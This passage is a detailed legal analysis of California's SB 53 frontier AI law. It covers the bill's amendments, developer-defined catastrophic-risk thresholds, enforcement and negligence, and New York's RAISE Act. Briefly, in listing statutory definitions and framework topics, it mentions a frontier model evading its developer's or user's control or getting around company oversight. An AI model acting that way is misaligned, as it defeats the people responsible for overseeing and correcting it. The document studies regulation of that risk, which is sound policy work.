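On July 8, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the bill. The act covered "large developers", then defined as anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

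The July 8 text did not mention capability thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding them and explained why in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing. The working group had quoted Google and OpenAI reporting how close their models were to thresholds the companies had set themselves, but it had not proposed making such thresholds compulsory. The committee concluded that these thresholds revealed more about how a company judged risk than a description of its testing procedures would. It added that outside experts could check a company's claims by testing its model against the same thresholds.

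Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, which went into the July 17 text. They cut the number of casualties in the harm definition from 100 to 50, added audits from 2030, and limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The new text required a developer to "comply with" its safety protocol as well as write, implement and publish it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told the hearing that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). In September, Wiener changed how precise those protocols had to be.

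### From "in specific detail" to an approach

The July 17 text required a protocol that "describes in specific detail" ten subjects, including the developer's testing procedures. On thresholds, the developer had to describe:

- the thresholds it used to tell whether a model "has attained a dangerous capability or poses a catastrophic risk";
- how it would assess whether a model had reached one;
- "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained".

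The September 5 text, which became law, replaced the protocol with a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and "applying mitigations" based on the results of those assessments.

The September wording arguably lets a company disclose much less. A company that wrote in its framework only that it consults biologists and sets thresholds in line with expert opinion would plainly have failed the July test, which required the thresholds themselves and a planned response to each. Under the September text, the company could argue that it has described its approach. The attorney general could reply that properly describing thresholds "used by" a company requires revealing what they are, but the July wording would have avoided that dispute. Wiener also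 removed a duty to describe how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments.

The September text also dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term. The July text had defined it as a model's ability to do any of four things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit murder, assault, extortion or theft with limited human intervention; or evade the control of its developer or user. Under that definition, developers chose how to detect these abilities, but the legislature had named them, so a critic could compare a company's threshold with the statute's wording.

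For example, the company with the $200 million model had a threshold that its model would reach only if it could guide an untrained person through every step of making a pathogen without a mistake. Under the July text, a critic could have asked whether a model that got biology students through most of the steps was already giving "expert-level assistance". If it was, the threshold missed the ability it was supposed to detect. That would have embarrassed the company, but the July text didn't require its threshold to be sensible.

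In September Wiener moved a revised version of the list into the definition of catastrophic risk. The listed conduct now falls within that definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each developer decides which capabilities could contribute to harm on that scale.

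Wiener had good reason to revise the July term, which covered assistance with any cyberattack, however small. A chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email arguably qualifies. If nearly every frontier model has a dangerous capability, the term doesn't help anyone identify the worrying ones. But Wiener could have limited the term to serious attacks and kept the requirement for specific detail. The revised list also excludes most help for human hackers, because a cyberattack now counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

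The July text would also have required developers to disclose when a model reached a threshold. The developer had to publish this in its report on the model, along with any action it took, and the first time a model reached a given threshold counted as an incident to report to the attorney general. The September text drops both requirements. It requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, which may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer also no longer has to explain why it decided to release the model.

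### The other September changes

The committee heard the bill again on September 11 because, as Bauer-Kahan explained, the Assembly had "substantially amended" it since July (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and lists more than a dozen changes.

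Wiener removed the audits on September 2, three days before the main rewrite. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. These audits were narrower than SB 1047's because the auditor would not have judged whether the protocol was good enough. The check on clarity would still have been useful, particularly once developers no longer had to write "in specific detail". Without an audit, the attorney general has to find out that a developer broke its protocol in some other way, such as from a whistleblower.

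The attorney general also lost the power the office would have had from 2027 to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had remarked that this would give the office "a ton of power". That overstated it, because the attorney general could not have changed the capability thresholds, or extended the law to companies with few resources or well behind the frontier, without new legislation. Still, if the compute threshold stopped identifying the right companies, the attorney general could have replaced it with a different measure. Under the September text, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes every year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the law therefore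 "lacks updateability".

Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted mid-sized companies from writing a framework. But Wiener extended some duties to smaller companies that the July 17 text had left out. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, must now publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower protections. The $500 million figure also includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The amendments also narrowed the framework's scope to models above 10^26 operations. In July the protocol had covered a large developer's smaller foundation models too, unless the company explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk.

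The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million is less simple than it sounds. The July text had several levels:

| Violation | July 17 maximum | September 5 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Either knowing or materially risky, but not both | $100,000 | $1 million, depending on severity |
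| Knowing and materially risky, first time | $1 million | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing and materially risky, repeated | $10 million | $1 million, depending on severity |

Only the worst repeat offenders benefited from the lower maximum. For an honest mistake, the maximum rose a hundredfold, and the company lost its right to correct a first violation without paying. A court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document, since the penalty depends on severity. The lower maximum for the worst repeat offenders matters more, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can easily afford $1 million, even several times over.

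Wiener also reduced what developers had to tell the state and the public. The July version required them to report any theft of a model's weights, but the September version required a report only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would have no duty to report it under this clause until someone was hurt. Developers would now send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, instead of publishing their assessments of those risks. The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The bill would now also bar cities and counties from passing their own laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

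SB 1047's central idea survived only in a statement of the legislature's intent. According to that statement, collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The July text also included the statement, but neither version made due care a duty.

### The working group's advice

Most of the working group's subjects appear in the bill, but Wiener often followed its advice more closely in July than in September.

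| Advice | July 17 text | Text that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risk management practices and test results | Practices in specific detail, plus results and the reasoning behind them | The developer's approach, plus summaries of results |
| Disclose outside testers' time and access before release | Required | Only the extent of their involvement |
| Strengthen independent assessment | Compliance audits from 2030 | No audits |
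| Protect good-faith researchers from legal action | Not included | Not included |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, perhaps including contractors | Included, with contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Collect incident reports from developers and the public | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Provide a way to change the scope metric | Attorney general could change it | Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
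| Focus on marginal risk | No exclusion for public information | Excludes information available in similar form elsewhere |
| Avoid generic measures of company size | $100 million in revenue, plus compute | $500 million in revenue, plus compute |

Independent evaluation is the subject on which the law departs furthest from the working group's report. In July the committee compared developers without auditors to students grading their own exams, and called outside audits essential. Its September analysis noted only that Wiener had removed a provision in line with the working group's emphasis. The report never proposed compulsory audits, so removing them did not contradict a specific recommendation. But neither version of the bill included the report's main proposal for helping outside testers, which was legal protection for researchers. A developer's framework must describe its approach to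 using third parties to assess risks, but a developer could presumably meet this requirement by saying that it rarely uses them.

The committee proposed the revenue test in July, citing the report's warning that compute alone was an imperfect way to choose which developers to cover. It took the $100 million figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published the week before. But the same chapter of the report advised against generic measures of company size, partly because small companies can build risky models too.

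### Company size and model risk

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". To support this, they quoted the working group's warning and its example of DeepSeek, the small Chinese company. The committee's September analysis quotes the letter at length.

The groups had read the report correctly, but their letter was less accurate about the bill. They wrote that SB 53 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. That revenue threshold applied to the framework requirement, but not to incident reports or whistleblower protections. Their other requests were also somewhat at odds with a concern about dangerous models escaping regulation. They wanted fewer reports on internal use, at least 60 days to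 correct violations, and no responsibility for models that others had substantially modified. They did not propose a way to measure a model's risk before its developer had tested it, and the working group had not solved that problem either.

Anthropic gave the main reply in its letter of support, saying the bill rightly exempted smaller companies, which were "less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The legislature took a similar position in the bill's findings. It wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but recognized that their models might become dangerous and require another law.

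This is a reasonable answer for most small companies, which can't afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The answer is weaker for a startup that has raised billions from investors but has little to sell yet. Such a company could train a frontier model and hire a safety team. Its revenue in the previous year has no bearing on what the model can do. The legislature could have covered such startups by counting spending on training as well as revenue.

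Anthropic's broader argument was that, without SB 53, companies building more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. It said the bill would formalize what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did. The law can help because a company that drops a safeguard must publish the change and justify it, but every company could still lower its standards openly. Anthropic had wanted liability for catastrophes alongside disclosure in 2024 for roughly this reason, but the bill it now supported created no such liability.

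Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and its other supporters included Common Sense Media, large unions and the University of California. The Secure AI Project and its allies described the requirements as minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. That was a good argument for passing the bill, but it also limits how much safer we should expect the law to make those companies.

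Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which Wiener had already replaced on July 8 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also complained that developers would have to document every conceivable misuse in impractical detail, but the July text concerned only catastrophic risks. By September the bill no longer demanded specific detail. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that they appreciated the change, but they wanted more amendments before they would drop their opposition.

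### The final votes

Legislators had little time to study the September text. The committee approved it 12–1 on September 11, after warning that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day.

The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 29–8 on September 13. This was the full Senate's first vote on the safety plans, which were not in the bill it passed in May, and senators could no longer amend them. The floor analysis for the vote correctly described the Department of Technology's new advisory role. But it also quoted an old statement from Wiener's office that the attorney general could adjust the bill's scope, and it stated that developers would have to disclose their capability thresholds, a requirement that was clearer in the July text than in the version senators were voting on.

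Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

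## SB 53 as enacted: how developer-defined thresholds work

Most of SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central provision, section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, leaves each large developer to decide how dangerous a model may be. The developer must set limits, publish an account of how it sets them, and then act on them.

A large frontier developer is a company above both of the law's scope thresholds, 10^26 operations to train a model and $500 million in revenue. A company meets the compute threshold as soon as it starts training a model of that scale. The 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the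 Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). xAI had crossed the compute threshold, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it had crossed the revenue threshold.

### Section 22757.12, step by step

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The duty to comply makes the company's commitments legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff.

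The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Five of them follow a model from testing to use:

1. Defining and assessing the thresholds that the developer uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". There may be several tiers.
2. Applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, based on the results.
3. Reviewing those results, and whether the safeguards are adequate, when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
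4. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
5. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The other five are incorporating outside standards and industry best practices, updating the framework, protecting the weights of unreleased models, responding to critical safety incidents, and making sure staff carry all this out. The law therefore sets the topics the framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address each one.

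The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or require the justification to be good, and nobody has the power to reject it. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a developer could work under a new rule for a month before the public sees it.

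When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. The developer has to summarize only the assessments it carried out under that framework. If the framework doesn't include testing a model's knowledge of radiological weapons, the developer has no result to summarize. The developer must also explain in its framework how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so it largely controls when a new report is required.

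For models in internal use, the developer sends summaries of any risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The company can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company might well redact a precise biological threshold, on the grounds that the details would help someone make a weapon. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general request the full version, but the office can issue subpoenas. It served one on OpenAI in September 2026 over incidents involving the company's models, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

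Section 22757.12 bans any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to formal documents, so it presumably covers a blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

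A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim can therefore still be a violation. The exemption retains a trace of SB 1047's reasonable care standard. A court can consider whether a company was reasonable in claiming that its model was safe, but this section does not let it consider whether releasing the model was reasonable.

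### Catastrophic risk and the developer's thresholds

The legislature did define the harm that thresholds are supposed to help prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

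- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. For example, the exclusion can apply to instructions that also appear in a public textbook, but not to instructions whose only other source is a rival's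 chatbot.

A developer has to turn this description of a disaster into something a tester can observe before anyone is hurt. For biological weapons, it must judge how much help is "expert-level", how likely an attacker with that help would be to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and how high that likelihood must be to count as "foreseeable and material". The law gives no figure for any of these, so two companies acting in good faith could set very different thresholds. One might add safeguards once a model helps a biology student more than a search engine does, and the other only once a model can fully replace an expert.

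Tech Policy Press criticized the definition as ambiguous and hard for whistleblowers to satisfy, and warned that companies interpret such wording in ways that narrow a law's scope. A company could do the same when writing its own thresholds. A court would review the company's interpretation in a whistleblower case, but the company can put that interpretation into its framework without a court reviewing it first.

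SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk constrains thresholds in one respect, the size of the disaster. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, focused on disasters that would kill thousands of people. Thresholds designed only for disasters of that size could miss a model that might help someone kill 60 people, which is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A company that relied on such thresholds would have trouble showing that it had described how it identifies what the law defines as catastrophic risks.

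### What "describes how" requires

It is unclear whether SB 53 requires companies to have capability thresholds at all. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September 11 hearing, said that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for developers' disclosures. Developers would only have to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The word "whether" suggests that "we don't" is an acceptable answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the law this way, arguing that a big AI company could in effect write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

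But eighteen pages later, the committee supported the opposite reading when it listed what a framework "must include", beginning with how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, "including the capability thresholds the developer will use". The Senate floor analysis has the same contradiction, since it uses "whether and how" but also states that developers must disclose their capability thresholds. The Assembly floor analysis described a framework that "details how the developer will address catastrophic harms" (California Legislature), which assumes that the developer will address them.

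SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to reviewing whether its safeguards are adequate, but not to explain why the company believes they are. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer, a lead writer of the working group's report, and Phillips-Robins (2025) read the law more generously and write that a framework must include that explanation.

California courts start with a statute's words and turn to committee analyses if the words are ambiguous. Since both sides could quote these analyses, the words would probably decide the matter, and they favor the stricter reading:

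- The framework has to describe "how" the developer approaches each subject, not whether it does.
- The law defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company can hardly implement a statement that it has no protocols.
- The threshold clause refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, and the mitigation clause depends on the results of assessing them. Both assume that thresholds exist.
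- The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of its findings calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

A large developer probably needs at least one threshold, and has to disclose enough about it for readers to understand what the company has committed to. A company that does essentially nothing would probably be breaking the law.

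The argument that thresholds must be measurable is weaker. The clause does not mention tests, scores or benchmarks, and Wiener removed the words "in specific detail" a week before the final votes. A court would be reluctant to put back what the legislature had just taken out. Someone could still argue that a threshold nobody can test is useless for identifying a dangerous capability, but a company could probably comply with a threshold such as "significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon" and leave its own experts to decide when a model has reached it.

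Vague wording also makes a framework harder to violate. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". A company that expects this kind of dispute with the attorney general has a reason to keep some of its wording ambiguous.

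A very high threshold could probably comply too. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only once a model can design and release a pathogen without any human help. The attorney general could argue that this threshold does not identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", because much weaker models might help someone kill more than 50 people. The company would reply that it has described its approach, that experts disagree about where the danger begins, and that the legislature left the choice of threshold to developers.

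The company would probably win against the attorney general, and both critics and supporters of the law agree on this. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes the law for not defining an adequate assessment or requiring any particular test. Singer and Phillips-Robins also write that the law leaves the standards and methods to the company. The attorney general would have a real chance only against a threshold so extreme that it could not reveal a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe, such as one that a model reaches by killing a million people.

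### Enforcement

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt or nearly hurt. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, whose main civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat. It also does not require the state to show that the company knew it was breaking its framework. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that a developer could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and wanted the state to pursue only material failures. Since the penalty depends on severity, courts can keep the fine small for most such errors.

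The law does not explain how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it available for 100 days, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or one for each day, with a maximum of $100 million.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under section 22757.15, which applies only to large developers.

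Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Stanford Law School's essay warns that AI cases will have to compete with consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work in a single office. Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight new staff at about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra funding. Some of that work, such as reviewing incident reports, later went to the Office of Emergency Services.

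Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that without audits, enforcement will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the mechanism as relying more on trust than on verification.

Whistleblowers therefore matter a great deal. A company that ignores its framework violates SB 53, so California's existing whistleblower law protects an engineer on any team who reports that the company ignored its threshold.

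An engineer who thinks the threshold itself is reckless is in a weaker position, because a reckless threshold may be legal. SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They also need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

No state body approves frameworks or thresholds, and SB 53 does not ban the release of any model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law has no "unreasonable risk" standard for releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a company can discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company does have to act if its own framework commits it to do so.

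Outside its whistleblower provisions, SB 53 does not mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to use other law. One candidate is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek court orders against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, so the state could try this even against a release that complied with SB 53.

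### The $200 million model under SB 53

Suppose the company that spent $200 million on computing power also had revenue of over $500 million last year, and therefore needs a framework. Its framework promises extra protection only once a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen without a mistake. Its model gets biology students through most of the steps, so the company releases it with ordinary filters.

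This is lawful under SB 53 because the company published a threshold, tested its model against it, and did what its framework required. The company has to summarize the test and its result, so outside biologists might learn how close the model came to the threshold and argue publicly that the threshold is far too high. The attorney general could agree with them but could not use SB 53 to make the company lower it. SB 53 does not require the company to show that it chose the threshold carefully, whereas under SB 1047 the state could have argued that no careful developer would have chosen it.

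The company could still be liable for its public statements. It can truthfully announce that the model did not reach the company's biological threshold. But if it announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk, the statutory definition of catastrophic risk applies instead of the company's threshold. Given the test results, the attorney general could argue that this claim was misleading and that no reasonable company would have made it.

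Now suppose the model completes every step with an untrained person. The framework then requires extra protection, but the company releases the model with only ordinary filters. It violates SB 53 on the day of release, even if nobody misuses the model. If its transparency report claims that it followed the framework, that is a second violation. If the report also omits the test result, it is probably not a compliant document, which would be a third. Counted this way, the company would owe at most $3 million, or 1.5% of what it spent on computing power. SB 1047's maximum for a single first violation would have been $20 million.

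Suppose a second company has the same model, test results and ordinary filters as the company in the first version of the example. But in its framework, it promised extra protection as soon as a model could guide biology students through most of the steps. Only the second company has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to promise less. Publicity and comparison with competitors encourage companies to promise more, but neither guarantees a minimum standard.

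The second company might also see the test results two weeks before launch, rewrite its framework to match the first company's, and release the model with ordinary filters. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a company could discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. That seems to be correct here, because the new framework is in force at release and the model is below its threshold. Section 22757.12 does not stop a company from raising a threshold in response to a model reaching it.

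The company could still make a mistake along the way:

- The old framework may have required something as soon as the test results came in, such as better security for the weights. If the company had not done this by the time the framework required it, changing the framework afterwards would not undo the violation.
- The company has to follow its own procedure for updates. If its framework requires board approval or a month's notice, a rushed change is a violation.
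- The company has 30 days to publish the new framework, but its transparency report is due by the time of release. If the report claims that the model is below "our threshold" while the website still shows the old one, readers will be misled.
- The justification has to be honest. "A competitor has already released a similar model" is a poor reason for weakening a safeguard, but it seems to be enough if it is the real one. "New research shows that our old test exaggerated the danger" would be a violation if the company had no such research.

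### What remains of the duty of care

SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care, but it leaves ordinary negligence law in place. Under section 5(c), the act's duties are "cumulative" with duties under other law, and the act does not relieve anyone of those other duties or limit existing rights and remedies. A company therefore can't defeat a negligence suit just by showing that it complied with SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, but victims keep their own claims under Civil Code section 1714.

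The legislature's statement about developers taking "due care" is in finding (p) of the act, and the state can't fine anyone for ignoring a finding. But this one might help a plaintiff persuade a judge that developers owe a duty to people harmed by a third party's use of the developers' models, which is one of the hardest issues in such a case. Judges consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists, and another finding describes concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" of AI systems built without "reasonable precaution". A developer would reply that the legislature passed a statutory duty of care in 2024 and chose not to include one in 2025.

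Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalize a company for failing to follow its framework, failing to file its reports or making false statements, but not for being careless about catastrophic risk. Brookings therefore overstates what the act does when it claims that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". A court could judge a company's care in a suit under other law, but it would apply a standard of reasonable care rather than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

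Published frameworks could be useful evidence in such a suit. Transformer predicted that they would help judges and juries decide what counts as an industry standard or reasonable care. The legislature described creating, using and publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice". If someone used the $200 million model to start an epidemic, the victims' lawyers could show the jury that competitors would have added safeguards sooner. They could also use the company's report to show that it knew how much the model could help a biology student. The company that raised its threshold two weeks before the launch would be in a worse position, because the jury could read both versions of its framework and its justification for the change.

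SB 1047 would have called for a similar comparison with other developers, but here the jury would make it after the epidemic. The comparison would help the victims only if other companies had stricter thresholds.

A company that ignored its threshold might be presumed negligent. California law allows this presumption when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute is meant to prevent, to a person it is meant to protect. Victims could argue that the presumption applies because a company that breaks its framework violates SB 53. The company would answer that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, not set a standard of conduct. The duty to comply with the framework weakens that answer, but it is hard to predict how a court would rule. If a court accepted the victims' argument, each company's framework would help define what counts as negligence for that company, so a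 company with a lax threshold would rarely face the presumption.

The state can also sue under other laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the suit accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and of misleading people about it. Bonta called the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance, a much older claim, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort, whether or not a company has broken its own framework. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

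## June 2025 to March 2026: New York's RAISE Act moves to California's model

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, when SB 53 still contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature replace it with a slightly stronger version of SB 53. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

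### The bill the legislature passed

Alex Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate three weeks later. The text both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), shares much of its vocabulary with SB 1047 but is only five pages long.

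It applied to any company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer spent more than $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, which means using the larger model or its outputs to train the smaller one.

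The distillation clause partly addressed Newsom's complaint that a law about large models misses dangerous small ones. Lapowsky writes in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the clause was meant to keep companies like China's DeepSeek under the law. It might not have done so, because the law would have applied only to companies that had spent $100 million on frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one made for $6 million would have been exempt.

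Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. It also had to describe the developer's cybersecurity, explain in detail how the developer would test for unreasonable risks, and put senior staff in charge of compliance. The attorney general could ask for an unredacted copy. The developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

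The bill did not mention capability thresholds or use the phrase "reasonable care". Developers would have chosen their own thresholds, but the state could have sued over a bad choice because the protections had to be reasonable. As under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that no reasonable protocol would contain the lax biological threshold of the company with the $200 million model. The state might have had less time to object, however, because New York required the protocol only before deployment, whereas SB 1047 required it before training. A company could therefore have published its protocol just before launch.

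Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. SB 1047 set a lower damage threshold of $500 million and also covered other harms of comparable severity, which New York's bill did not.

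Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. Even if no one was hurt, the theft of a model's weights, for example, counted as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the $200 million model, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been higher, at $20 million, but that penalty generally required harm or an imminent threat, which New York did not require.

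### The release ban

The second subdivision of section 1421, a single sentence, provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

SB 1047's ban was almost the same, and neither bill defined "unreasonable". Both bans covered a company's internal use of its own model, with exceptions for purposes such as training and testing.

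The main difference was in New York's definition of critical harm. When another person did the damage, the harm counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

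The second condition could have made the ban ineffective in the cases that most worried its supporters. Suppose a model gives terrorists a one in a thousand chance of starting an epidemic that they could not have started otherwise. Many people would call that risk unreasonable, but an attack with those odds is hardly a probable consequence of releasing the model, so the developer could argue that the epidemic would not count as a critical harm. A court might have read "probable" loosely, since under a strict reading the ban would rarely apply to weapons, but the wording would have favored the developer.

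The third condition made the developer's conduct relevant. Under SB 1047, a careful company could still have violated the ban if its model was too risky. In New York, a company could have defended itself by showing that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the attacker, although the state would have answered that the company could have delayed the release.

New York's ban was easier to enforce than SB 1047's but probably covered less misuse. Critics paid more attention to the vagueness of "unreasonable risk". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the phrase meant. The attorney general would have had that discretion in deciding whether to sue, but would then have had to persuade a court.

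### Hochul's rewrite

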